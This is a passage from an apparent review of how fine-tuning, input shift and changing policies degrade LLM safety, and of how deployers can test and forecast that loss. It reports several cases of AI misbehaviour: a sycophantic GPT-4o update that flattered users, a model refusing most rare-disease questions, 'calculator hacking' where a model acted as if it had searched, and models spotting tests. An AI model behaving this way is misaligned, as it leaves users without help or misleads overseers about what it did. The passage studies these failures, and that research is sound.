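Bad data and context confusion also look different inside the model. *Context Confusion* cites earlier research in which different kinds of bad data produced nearly the same internal direction, with cosine similarities above 0.8, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. With context confusion, the directions behind gender bias, careless data sharing and physical danger were almost perpendicular to one another. Bad data seems to strengthen a general trait, such as a disposition to be harmful, while context confusion seems to spread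 one specific habit at a time. A deployer can in principle filter out bad advice or insecure code, but filtering can't catch answers that are correct in their original context.

### Which explanations compete?

Shallow alignment and refusal directions are largely two descriptions of the same event. Guo and colleagues measured the weakened refusal signal at the first word of the reply, where Qi and colleagues found the largest changes in output. Plausibly, large early updates change the first word from refusal to compliance, and the model then continues as it would any compliant reply. Resemblance to harmful data and unlearned caution would make that change more likely. The geometric argument further explains how the updates produce the change, but the sequence could hold without it.

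Researchers mainly disagree about whether fine-tuning overrides safety behaviour or erases it, and the answer may depend on how much training the model gets. Guo and colleagues partly restored refusals without further training by starting the reply with a fixed refusal phrase. This cut harmful compliance from 59.6% to 2.1% in one version of Llama, but only from 85.7% to 34.9% in another. When they trained on 5,000 examples instead of 100, Llama lost general ability too, and its score on the knowledge test fell from an initial 69% to 28%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. At that point, ordinary forgetting explains the loss of refusals.

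*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* lists another possible cause, called elasticity, in which a model quickly reverts towards its pretrained behaviour because it saw far more pretraining data than alignment data. This would explain why fine-tuned models tend to become more compliant rather than random. If elasticity is the cause, more safety training should help, but the evidence is mixed. Guo and colleagues gave some models 10,000 extra safety examples before the harmless fine-tuning. With these examples, Llama ended at 59.6% harmful compliance instead of 75.4%, but Qwen ended at 67.5% instead of 63.6%. This doesn't rule out elasticity, because 10,000 examples are still very few compared with the pretraining data.

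Context confusion is compatible with all of these explanations, because it concerns which habits a model applies, not whether it refuses. The difference matters when a deployer diagnoses a failure. If the booking assistant starts explaining how to forge a passport, its refusals have weakened, and a few safety examples may restore them. If it tells a caller a guest's room number, it may be following its training data faithfully, and correcting it requires data about callers and room numbers.

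## What does concept drift add?

Under concept drift, the right response to an input differs from the one the model learned, so the model can fail by behaving exactly as its developer trained it to. The right response can vary between applications running at the same time, and it can change within one application as laws and policies change.

### One question, three right answers

Suppose three applications built on the same model receive the question "What is the maximum daily dose of paracetamol?"

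| Application | A good answer |
|---|---|
| General chatbot | Gives the usual adult limit of 4 grams in 24 hours, and warns that some people need less and that many cold remedies also contain the drug |
| Hospital pharmacist's tool | Gives limits by body weight, liver function and route, without the warnings meant for the public |
| Children's tutor | Gives no dose to act on, and tells the child to ask an adult about medicines |

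The chatbot's answer could mislead a pharmacist treating a very light patient, and the tutor's answer would be useless to her. Suppose no answer is acceptable in more than one application, and the chatbot sends 70% of these questions, the hospital 20% and the tutor 10%. A model given only the question can then answer acceptably at most 70% of the time, however well its developer trained it.

A system prompt that identifies the application removes this limit, provided the model has learned how the standard depends on context. OpenAI relies on this in its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the Spec combines a few hard rules, which no deployer can override, with many defaults that deployers and users can change.

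The right response sometimes depends on something a prompt can't establish, such as whether the customer is trustworthy. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that its Daybreak programme began offering approved security defenders two levels of access in August 2026. Similarly, Askell and Carlsmith wrote *Claude's Constitution* for Anthropic's general-access models and noted that some specialised models don't fully fit it.

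### When general rules misfire in specialist work

Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, gave a model that Anthropic released in June 2026 questions from eight biomedical tests, without a system prompt. It refused a substantial share of the questions on six of them:

| Test | Questions refused |
|---|---|
| MedXpertQA, specialist questions with images | 8.0% |
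| MedXpertQA, specialist questions in text | 12.4% |
| MedQA, licensing exam questions | 17.4% |
| PubMedQA, questions about research abstracts | 20.0% |
| PathVQA, questions about tissue images | 41.5% |
| RareBench, diagnosis of rare diseases | 99.4% |

Two earlier Claude models and GPT-5 refused at most 0.4% of questions on the text tests. Difficulty doesn't explain the refusals on MedQA. Fable 5 missed 258 of the 1,273 questions, mostly because it refused them, and all three other models answered 215 of those correctly. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was 96.6%.

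The RareBench prompt described the model as a decision support system for a specialist physician, so it supplied the professional context. Replacing it with a neutral request recovered only 104 of the 1,115 refused cases. A hospital probably couldn't have fixed the refusals by rewording its prompt.

Okonkwo and colleagues could not identify the cause of the RareBench refusals. All of them came back with no text, which suggests that a separate filter blocked the answers. Anthropic describes a classifier for dangerous biology and chemistry, but the refused cases were mostly ordinary descriptions of inherited disease. If a filter outside the model was responsible, fine-tuning the model wouldn't help either.

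These refusals probably fell short of Anthropic's own standard too. Askell and Carlsmith list poor answers to medical questions "out of excessive caution" among the faults they want Claude to avoid. The failure may therefore be mainly due to covariate shift, because a safeguard designed for general traffic was applied to a concentrated stream of medical questions. Anthropic reported that the safeguard affected fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but a rare-disease clinic could have learned very little from that figure about its own sessions.

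Refusals were far rarer in the multilingual medical test *HealMed*, but it counted only explicit refusals that gave no useful information. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of mental health conversations, uses a wider definition that includes changing the subject when the person expected an answer. By that definition, a model with an almost perfect score on *HealMed* could still often refuse people who need to talk.

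The kind of task also affects how often models refuse harmless requests. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* tested 72 models on harmless instructions to a care robot, and they refused 11.9% on average. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5%, but only 0.2% of the MedQA questions. Across the 72 models, refusing harmless instructions had no significant correlation with carrying out harmful ones, so safety here doesn't seem to require needless refusals.

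General-purpose training can also make a model too compliant for specialist work. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) gave models made-up medical evidence, which often misled them. An automated judge found no refusals in 1,600 sampled answers, even to potentially hazardous questions. A pharmacist would want the tool to object that the evidence looked wrong, rather than refuse or comply.

Some specialist standards don't involve refusal. A molecular tumour board is a group of experts who use a patient's genetic results to choose cancer treatments. *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026) tests whether models can recognise treatment recommendations that are only partly supported and need an expert's review. It calls any failure to do so "clinical over-refusal", even when the model labels the recommendation as fully supported. The name is misleading because a model that makes that mistake is too permissive.

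### Laws and policies that changed

The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* became law and took effect on August 1, 2025, according to the bill's official history, *HB1806* (2025). It bars companies from offering therapy to the public through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Licensed professionals may use AI for scheduling, billing and record-keeping, but may not let it make independent therapeutic decisions, detect emotions or communicate therapeutically with clients. The penalty is up to $10,000 per violation.

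The act counts "offering emotional support, reassurance, or empathy" to someone in distress as therapeutic communication when it happens in a clinical or professional setting. Suppose a client writes to a clinic's assistant, "I couldn't leave the house again today and I feel awful." In July 2025, the clinic might have wanted the assistant to comfort her and suggest a breathing exercise. A month later, the same model could still answer the same message by offering an appointment, but comforting her might break the law.

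The right response also depends on where the client lives. *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026) reports that five more states followed Illinois and Nevada in restricting these chatbots. One of them is Colorado, whose law took effect on August 12. According to Lopopolo's *U.S. states are all over the map on how to regulate AI* (2026), a chatbot can be legal in one state and expose its maker to criminal charges in another. Newsday reports that some apps blocked users in states with bans, which avoids retraining but leaves those users without the app. Many of the laws don't cover general chatbots such as ChatGPT.

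Developers also revise their own standards. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list four updates to the Model Spec in less than a year:

| Date | Some of the changes |
|---|---|
| September 12, 2025 | Rules for agents about staying within an agreed scope; a new style of refusal that gives safe help where possible |
| October 27, 2025 | Guidance on signs of delusion and mania; a section discouraging emotional reliance on the assistant |
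| December 18, 2025 | Principles for users aged 13 to 17 |
| August 18, 2026 | Clearer guidance on relationships with teenagers and on questions with false premises |

The new refusal style is concept drift because it changes the preferred response to requests the models already received. Most of the rules for agents are not, because they cover situations that earlier versions didn't address.

Anthropic published its first constitution in May 2023 and replaced it on January 21, 2026. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) describes a move from rigid rules to reasoning from principles. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI 'constitution' for Claude* (2026), one reason was that Claude had struggled to apply the old guidelines to new situations. Anthropic therefore changed its standard partly to handle covariate shift better. Askell and Carlsmith expect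 the document to change again in important ways.

### Why a frozen fine-tune keeps the old standard

A fine-tuned model reflects the developer's standard at the time of fine-tuning, plus whatever the deployer's examples taught it. The developer trains later revisions of that standard into later models, but the fine-tuned copy doesn't change. If a clinic fine-tuned a model in July 2025 on kind replies to distressed clients, its assistant would still give such replies.

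Moving to a newer base model doesn't necessarily solve this. If the clinic fine-tunes the new model on its old conversations without revising them, it teaches the old standard again. A system prompt can also contain outdated rules, but the clinic can rewrite it in an afternoon.

Developers have a similar problem on a larger scale. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey, notes that the usual RLHF process assumes one round of alignment on a fixed set of preferences, and that repeating the whole process for every new rule is impractical. It describes continual alignment as minimising

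(loss on current preferences) + λ × (distance from earlier aligned behaviour) − γ × (memory of past preferences)

where λ and γ set the strength of the last two terms. They protect good behaviour that should survive the update, but also hold the model back where the standard has changed. Suppose the earlier model gave the old answer 99.9% of the time. The new answer now has a reward 1 higher, and the training uses the KL penalty from RLHF with β = 0.2. At the optimum, the odds of the new answer are e⁵, or about 148, times higher than before, but the model still gives it only 13% of the time.

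*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) studied a related effect in a simulation of a person who uses an aligned assistant. When social norms changed suddenly, an assistant with fixed alignment held the person to the obsolete values. Weakening the alignment as the person fell behind the new norms let the person adapt. These results come from equations, not observations of real users. A developer also wouldn't want to weaken every safeguard whenever opinion shifted.

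Few studies directly measure how far deployed models lag behind a changed policy. The closest is *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026), which scored older and newer OpenAI models against the current Model Spec on 596 prompts. GPT-4o complied on 72%, o3 on 80%, GPT-5 Instant on 82% and GPT-5 Thinking on 89%. The later GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 84% and 87%.

Guo and Wolfe expected some increase simply because the document had changed since OpenAI trained the older models, but they didn't measure how much. OpenAI calls this effect small. The scores partly support that view, since GPT-5 Thinking came out before the last three revisions of 2025 and still scored highest. But GPT-5 Thinking was also the grader and may have favoured its own answers. Scoring each model against both the current document and the version in force when it was trained would separate the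 effect of policy changes from that of better alignment.

Some of the lag between a specification and a model's behaviour is deliberate. OpenAI usually writes the Model Spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead of its current models. A developer can close that gap with its next model, but the gap grows for a frozen fine-tuned model with each relevant revision.

### Why more old data doesn't help

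Suppose a model is perfect by the old standard, and the right answer then changes on 5% of an application's inputs. The model now fails on those 5%. More training examples labelled by the old standard can't reduce the error rate, because their labels still give the old answers.

Importance weighting doesn't help either, because it changes how much each example counts but not its label. If every old example of a distressed message has a comforting reply, giving those examples ten times the weight only reinforces that reply.

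Adding correct examples helps, but outdated ones can outweigh them. Suppose a deployer has 5,000 examples whose answers are now wrong and adds 500 correct examples of the same inputs. A model that reproduces the frequencies in its data would give the new answer 500/5,500, or about 9%, of the time. With 10,000 outdated examples, the share would fall to about 5%. Deleting all the outdated examples would raise it to 100%. Real models don't copy frequencies so exactly, but a deployer should remove or relabel outdated examples before collecting more.

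On an old test set, the outdated model would score 100% and a fully corrected one only 95%, so a deployer who trusted the test would reject the correction.

The theory by Nguyen and colleagues shows when old data becomes not just useless but harmful. Suppose an output is a weighted sum of many independent inputs of equal variance. Let w be the list of true weights in training and v the list at test time. The researchers used ridge regression, which starts from weights of zero and moves towards w as it sees more data. In units where each input has variance 1, the error is

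with no data: |v|²

with unlimited data: |w − v|² = |w|² − 2|w||v| cos θ + |v|²

where θ is the angle between w and v. Unlimited data is better than none only if

(|v| / |w|) cos θ > 1/2

Suppose a model has a single input, whose true weight falls from 2 to 0.8. With no data, the model predicts with a weight of 0 and has an error of 0.8² = 0.64. With unlimited old data, it uses a weight of 2 and has an error of 1.2² = 1.44. If the true weight falls only to 1.2, the two errors swap and the old data helps. The threshold is a new weight of 1, where the two errors are equal. With well-tuned regularisation, the error moves steadily from one value to the other as data grows, and the threshold doesn't depend on how noisy the data is.

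A version of the 5% example fits this theory. Suppose inputs responsible for a share q of |w|² keep their effect, while the others lose theirs. The error is then q|w|² with no old data and (1 − q)|w|² with unlimited old data. For q = 0.95, old data reduces the error from 0.95|w|² to 0.05|w|² at best. Old data does harm overall only when q is below one half, so a small policy change doesn't justify discarding all of it.

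When some inputs vary more than others, a model needs more data to learn the effects of those that vary little. If those are the effects that changed, the error can fall at first and then rise as the training data grows. For example, a model might learn a company's general policy first and a rare, obsolete exception to it later.

Nguyen and colleagues found the same pattern in small transformers, the type of network behind language models, that learned a linear rule from examples in their input. When the final question followed a sufficiently different rule, adding examples made the answer worse. More training data also reduced accuracy on two small-image datasets when few of the useful features remained reliable. None of these experiments used an aligned language model, which is built on a pretrained model rather than trained from scratch. Still, they suggest that deployers should be careful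 about filling prompts with old worked examples.

### When the provider changes the model

An application's behaviour can also change when the company serving its model updates the model, even if the application's prompt, users and standard stay the same. Chen, Zaharia and Zou drew attention to this in 2023 by comparing the versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that OpenAI served in March and June of that year. A deployer who sees only that answers have become worse could easily confuse such a change with concept drift.

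OpenAI documents several recent cases. In June 2025, it withdrew a version of o4-mini less than a week after releasing it. The update was meant to improve the length of answers, but automated monitoring found an increase in flagged content. In January 2026, OpenAI shortened the thinking time for some ChatGPT settings of GPT-5.2 and unintentionally shortened it for another setting, which it restored on February 4. For more than three weeks, users of that setting would have had a model with less thinking time, even if they had changed nothing themselves.

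Model updates reach deployers as well as ChatGPT users. OpenAI changed the style of GPT-5.2 Instant in both ChatGPT and the API in February 2026, and did the same with GPT-5.5 Instant in May. When it retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March, existing conversations continued automatically on newer models.

A provider update can also introduce a new standard, sometimes before the written policy changes. OpenAI began updating GPT-5 Instant on October 3, 2025 to better recognise and support people in distress, more than three weeks before it expanded the Model Spec's guidance on mental health. The update was probably an improvement for most users, but it could have made compliance harder for therapists in Illinois, whose AI tools are no longer allowed to detect emotions or comfort clients.

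If a provider offers fixed versions of a model, a deployer can avoid such surprises by choosing one, but will also miss useful changes to the standard.

### How can a deployer detect a changed standard?

A deployer can detect covariate shift without judging any answers. It can compare this month's messages with last month's, for example by topic, length or language, and investigate if they differ. Under pure concept drift, such as when a new law changes which answers are correct, the messages and the model's replies look the same as before. Standard drift detectors that track a model's error rate will detect this only if someone supplies labels based on the new standard.

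If those labels were perfectly reliable, a small random sample could be enough to detect a common change. When 5% of answers have become wrong, 59 fresh judgements give a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong answer. A change that affects one input in a thousand would require about 3,000 judgements for the same chance.

Disagreement between people makes concept drift harder to detect. Suppose fresh judgements normally disagree with the old labels 27% of the time, as InstructGPT's labellers did with one another, and 73% of the time on inputs where the standard has changed. If the standard has changed on 5% of inputs, overall disagreement rises only from 27% to 29.3%. The deployer would need about 1,500 judgements for that rise to be twice its standard error.

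Many changes are announced. A clinic that reads the Illinois act can search its logs for messages from distressed clients and ask a lawyer and a therapist to judge them, which takes far fewer labels than random sampling. Gradual changes in what people find acceptable are not announced, so detecting them still requires random samples.

Automated judges can apply a new standard only if someone gives it to them. Guo and Wolfe put the current Model Spec and a short rubric for each prompt in the grader's instructions, and checked the rubrics against human labels. A judge that relies on what it learned in training may approve outdated answers from the model it is checking.

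## Can a loss of safety be measured or predicted before release?

A deployer can test a fine-tuned model before releasing it, but two careful tests of the same training recipe may give noticeably different results. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) measured the size of these differences in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B on 14,624 harmless examples from either Dolly or Alpaca, and saved a copy of the model after each of five passes over the data. They repeated every run with five random seeds, which fix the random choices in training, such as the order of the examples. They counted how many of SORRY-Bench's 440 harmful requests each copy fulfilled.

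Fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful in every case, but the size of the increase was uncertain. In the most extreme case, after four passes over Dolly, Llama fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another. Chance variation in the answers alone would usually spread five such scores over less than 5 percentage points.

Some of the variation comes from random sampling during the test. Chat models usually pick each token at random from their predicted probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of 0.7, repeated tests of a single copy gave different scores, and the spread was generally wider for fine-tuned models than for the originals. When prompted for abuse aimed at Asian students, one copy of Llama produced a reprimand on one attempt and the abuse on another. The fine-tuned Llama models were also more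 harmful on average at 0.7 than at 0, though Mistral showed no clear difference. Deployers should test at the temperature their users will get.

### When the judge misreads the answers

A year later, members of the same group at Canada's National Research Council looked at what the scores were measuring. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned four models on five harmless datasets. Four of the datasets had answers that a program could check, so the researchers could pick the most accurate version of each model, as a deployer would. They then sent the models 1,840 harmful requests, and Llama Guard 3, a model that Meta trained to detect unsafe content, judged the responses. These are the shares it labelled unsafe:

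| Fine-tuning data | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.4% | 5.1% | 27.0% | 6.8% |
| School mathematics | 11.2% | 6.9% | 8.5% | 7.0% |
| Science questions with reasoning | 10.8% | 3.6% | 14.2% | 5.7% |
| Multiple-choice science | 10.7% | 6.5% | 48.7% | 35.8% |
| True-or-false reading questions | 17.1% | 7.8% | 5.2% | 7.1% |

Qwen models trained on multiple-choice science questions learned to answer everything with a single letter, including harmful requests. Llama Guard labelled many of those letters unsafe, so the training appeared to make the models far more dangerous. A Llama model trained on true-or-false questions replied "FALSE" to a request for help destroying the evidence of a murder, and Llama Guard labelled that unsafe too. Llama Guard's own training data probably included few exchanges like these, so it was affected by covariate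 shift as well.

This can also make a repair look better than it is. SafeLoRA, a method that adjusts the weight changes to preserve safety, cut the rate for Qwen3 4B after multiple-choice training from 48.7% to as low as 4.5%. It also made the answers more coherent, so the gain in safety was probably much smaller than 44 percentage points.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend reporting perplexity alongside every safety score. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a language model, and a high value is a sign that the answers may be nonsense. They also suggest rewriting safety tests in the format the application uses. A model that answers only with option letters can still do harm, and they cite evidence that models often comply with harmful requests posed as forced choices that they would refuse as open questions.

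Even when a model's answers are coherent, whether it seems less safe can depend on the benchmark. After training on mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful responses much less often than before on SORRY-Bench, but more often on a set of 500 clearly harmful requests from another collection. Khan and colleagues found similar conflicts between benchmarks for medical and legal models.

The conclusion can also depend on the definition of failure. As Llama 3.2 1B trained longer on Alpaca, it complied with more requests, but Llama Guard rated fewer of its responses harmful. Both can happen because a response can count as compliance and still be harmless. For example, when a user asked one of the models in Fraser and colleagues' study for insults to use at a family dinner, it produced a bland sentence about the economy, which counted as compliance.

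### What should a deployer test?

The hotel chain could start by running a random sample of its guests' messages with the real system prompt, documents, tools and output format. The output format can matter a lot. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study by Dickson of nine open models fine-tuned on insecure code. The models gave misaligned answers only 0.68% of the time, but the rate doubled when the questions asked for a structured data format.

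Ordinary messages will contain few harmful requests, so the chain also needs a set of test messages written to resemble what a malicious guest might send. It should report the two results separately, because the random sample estimates how often the assistant fails in normal use, while the written set estimates how it responds to a request that may arrive once a month.

The original model should answer the same messages as the fine-tuned model, under the same conditions. Suppose each answers 1,000 messages. Both fail on 20, only the fine-tuned model fails on another 15, and only the original fails on another 5. Fine-tuning has raised the failure rate by 1 percentage point, with a standard error of about 0.45 points. If the two models answered different messages, the standard error would be about 0.76 points, and the same increase would be hard to distinguish from chance.

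Training several copies with different seeds shows whether one training recipe is reliably safer than another. But the chain will release only one copy, so it has to test that one. It should score refusals, privacy and honesty separately, since Elcock and colleagues found that fine-tuning improved some behaviours and damaged others. It should also check that the assistant can still book a room, because a model that refuses everything would pass any test made up only of harmful requests.

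Finally, people need to check the automated judge. The judge that Fraser and colleagues used had agreed with human labels at a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. That may be enough to compare models that fail often, but rare failures are harder to measure. Suppose 10 of 10,000 responses are harmful, and the judge catches 80% of harmful responses but wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. It will flag 8 harmful responses and about 100 harmless ones, which suggests a failure rate of 1.1% when the true rate is 0.1%. People can read all 108 flagged responses, but they would have to read thousands more to find the two that the judge missed. An easier way to estimate how often the judge misses harmful responses is to test it on responses already known to be harmful.

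### What 3,000 clean trials establish

Suppose the assistant gets through 3,000 independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting that equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.1%

The chain can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.1%. In general, n trials without a failure give an upper bound of about 3/n. A rate of 0.1% would mean 1,000 failures in a million messages. Lowering the bound to one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 trials without a failure.

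The bound applies only to inputs drawn the same way as the test inputs. If 2% of the 3,000 trials involved tools, the chain has only 60 clean trials with tools, which bound the failure rate on such inputs at about 4.9%. An agent that uses tools for 90% of its inputs could then fail about 4.4% of the time without contradicting the test. The same scarcity reduced the effective sample size when a developer reweighted its own results.

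Trials are also less independent than they look. If the 3,000 trials are ten answers to each of 300 messages, and the ten answers to a message nearly always agree, the bound is closer to 1%. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) had this problem with 1,500 simulated conversations covering 15 kinds of misbehaviour. Conversations about the same misbehaviour were similar, and allowing for this made the intervals 2.6 to 3.3 times as wide, about as wide as they would have been with 140 to 220 independent conversations.

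A judge that misses failures weakens the bound further. If it catches only 80% of them, 3,000 trials without a flag put the true failure rate below about 0.125%.

### Replaying real conversations

A developer with an earlier model in use can sample that model's real inputs. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did this at OpenAI. They took conversations that users had held with one ChatGPT model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the next model write the reply. They used the share of bad replies to forecast how often the new model would reply badly in real use. They later compared the forecasts with real use, analysing about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

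The method predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases where the rate of a type of forbidden content changed by at least half between releases. OpenAI's usual test, a set of prompts that had caused trouble before, did so in 7 of the 13. But for GPT-5.4, the new method did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's. Its worst error was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2.

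The largest errors came mainly from differences between the simulation and the live product, not from changes in the inputs. The researchers also had GPT-5.4 replay conversations from its own release, which removed the difference in inputs, and most of the largest errors remained. Without the differences between the simulation and the product, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. This is a strong reason for a deployer to test with its real tools. It is weaker evidence that input shift is harmless, because consecutive ChatGPT models receive similar kinds of messages, while a new application might receive different ones.

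Another advantage of testing with real conversations is that a model is less likely to recognise the test, which may make it behave better than it would with users. When asked to tell tests from real use, GPT-5.2 labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each kind of traditional evaluation, but only 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for replayed conversations was close to 5.4%.

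A deployer whose application has no users yet could start with public conversations. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent ChatGPT traffic. That is surprisingly good for data from 2023 and 2024, but the result is for a general chatbot.

Tests before release still cannot reliably detect rare failures. With about 700,000 conversations, Williams and colleagues could expect to find a new kind of misbehaviour only if it occurred at least three times per 100,000 replies and their automated audit noticed anything that appeared ten times. A catastrophe that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a sample of that size.

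### The GPT-4o sycophancy update

A test on real users' inputs can still miss a loss of safety if it measures the wrong thing. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

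OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed its checks. The offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small share of real users who were given the new model in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' reactions. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users.

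By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had noticed a problem. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began a rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, so the standard had not changed, but the model's weights had. One of several changes in training was an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the reward that had limited sycophancy. The trial then judged the model partly by the same kind of rating. If people tend to approve of flattery, a model trained on their ratings will do well in such a trial, however representative the users are.

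The inputs may have contributed too. OpenAI wrote that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. Flattery does more damage in those conversations than in a request for a recipe. OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would treat personality and honesty problems as grounds for blocking a release.

### Forecasting misalignment from the training data

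Predicting a problem before training would save compute. Chen and colleagues built a benchmark for this with more than 5,000 questions, covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of misbehaviour. Each question consists of a model, a dataset and a kind of misbehaviour, such as deception or sycophancy, and the task is to estimate the probability that fine-tuning will make the misbehaviour more common.

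To find the answers, the researchers fine-tuned the models and asked them 200 multiple-choice questions about each misbehaviour, repeating each question 20 times. An increase counted only if it was statistically significant and larger than the model's usual drift after fine-tuning on harmless questions and answers. The final test used the five most capable models and datasets that the forecaster had not seen.

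In their own forecaster, one language model inspects the dataset and writes a short report on any worrying patterns, then another scores how strongly the data pushes towards each misbehaviour. A logistic regression combines each score with how often that misbehaviour has increased in other fine-tuned models and how often the model showed it before fine-tuning.

The table gives each method's AUROC, the chance that the method assigns a higher probability to a randomly chosen case where misbehaviour increased than to one where it did not. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

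| Forecasting method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The model predicts its own behaviour | 0.448 |
| Frontier models, asked directly | 0.48–0.65 |
| An open model fine-tuned on the task | 0.682 |
| Past frequency of each misbehaviour alone | 0.713 |
| Frontier models shown results from weaker models | 0.72–0.76 |
| Chen and colleagues' forecaster | 0.801 |

When asked directly whether misbehaviour would increase, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 were right 48.8% and 51.0% of the time on a balanced set of cases, which is about chance. The new forecaster was right 69.7% of the time. But in practice, misbehaviour increased in only about 22% of cases. If the forecaster is equally accurate whether or not misbehaviour increases, only about 40% of the increases it predicts would occur.

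The predictor also barely depends on which model the deployer plans to train. Three of its four inputs are the same for every model, and the fourth does worse than chance on its own. This is a serious weakness because, in the multilingual experiments, the same harmless data made Gemma comply with more harmful requests and Qwen with fewer.

The researchers also used the forecasts to remove 244 of 1,000 examples from a public collection of ordinary conversations. Training on the rest reduced misalignment on the multiple-choice questions in all four models they compared. But for GPT-4.1, removing 244 examples at random worked better. In open-ended conversations, filtering with the forecasts had no clear benefit over training on the whole collection.

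Much of the benchmark's data contains deliberate flaws, but the main problem for the hotel chain is that the labels count only increases beyond the drift that harmless fine-tuning normally causes. That drift is the loss the chain is worried about. A low forecast would mean that the booking conversations are probably no worse than other harmless data, which can already weaken refusals considerably.

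### Do input shift or internal changes predict the loss?

Fine-tuning can reduce safety more when the new data is similar to the developer's alignment data than when it is different, so a large distance between the two is not a reliable warning sign. Hsiung and colleagues aligned copies of Llama-2-7B with 5,000 safety examples, chosen to be either as similar as possible to the later fine-tuning data or as different as possible. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, the copies aligned with similar examples gave harmful responses 44.7% of the time, compared with 39.7% for those aligned with dissimilar examples. When the fine-tuning data also included some safety examples, the gap grew to 10.3 percentage points.

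The relationship with similarity is also too inconsistent to use in reverse. With only 1,000 safety examples, selecting them at random did worse than selecting either the most similar or the least similar ones.

When only the inputs change, there is even less information for predicting a loss of safety. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* found that the distance between sets of prompts was a poor predictor even of helpfulness. A deployer can use a distance score to detect that its inputs are unfamiliar and need testing, but not to predict how many harmful requests the model will carry out.

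The total change in a model's internal representations is also a poor guide to how much safety it has lost. In *Safety Anchor* (2026), ordinary training on a harmless task moved these representations further than did a stress test that restored the model's harmful abilities. Changes in particular layers may be more informative. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) ranked harmless examples by their representations in the layers most sensitive to safety. Training on the 1,000 highest-ranked examples greatly changed how Llama models represented harmful requests, while training on the 1,000 lowest-ranked examples had little effect. More than half of the highest-ranked Alpaca answers were point-by-point lists, which a person checking for dangerous content would have no reason to remove.

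Gradients give a similar signal. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) compared the gradients of insecure code with those of the unrelated harmful behaviours that appeared after training on it, and matching them gave an AUROC of up to 0.865. Filtering harmless-looking data in this way removed examples that included failed tool calls, arithmetic told as stories and plain coding tasks.

These methods can help a deployer choose which examples to leave out, but they can't show that the rest are safe. In the experiment by Guo and colleagues, training on even the least suspicious Alpaca examples badly weakened refusals. A deployer whose dataset looks clean therefore still has to train the model and test it. The tests should include the final version, because Springer and colleagues cite cases in which a model stayed safe for several training steps and then abruptly became unsafe.

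## What keeps alignment intact when inputs and weights change?

The remedies available to developers and deployers depend on what they can change. Developers can change how they train a model before anyone builds on it. Deployers who fine-tune control their own training run, and can edit the weights afterwards if they have access to them. Deployers who only write prompts can change only the text that goes into the model and the text that comes out.

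### Teaching the reasons before the examples

A set of good example chats usually fits more than one principle, and a model may learn the wrong one. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tried to control which principle a model learns by adding a training stage between pretraining and the usual alignment fine-tuning on example chats. The developer writes a model spec, a document that describes how the model should behave and why, then generates many varied documents that discuss the spec and trains the model to predict their text, as in pretraining.

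Li and colleagues demonstrated this using chats that expressed preferences about cheese, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. These could reflect a general preference for affordable things or for American things, or nothing beyond opinions about cheese. The researchers trained one copy of the Llama 3.1 8B base model on documents that explained the preferences by affordability, and another on documents that explained them by American culture. They then fine-tuned both copies identically on the cheese chats. Afterward, the affordability copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the America copy took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Copies trained on the documents but not on the cheese chats showed these values less strongly.

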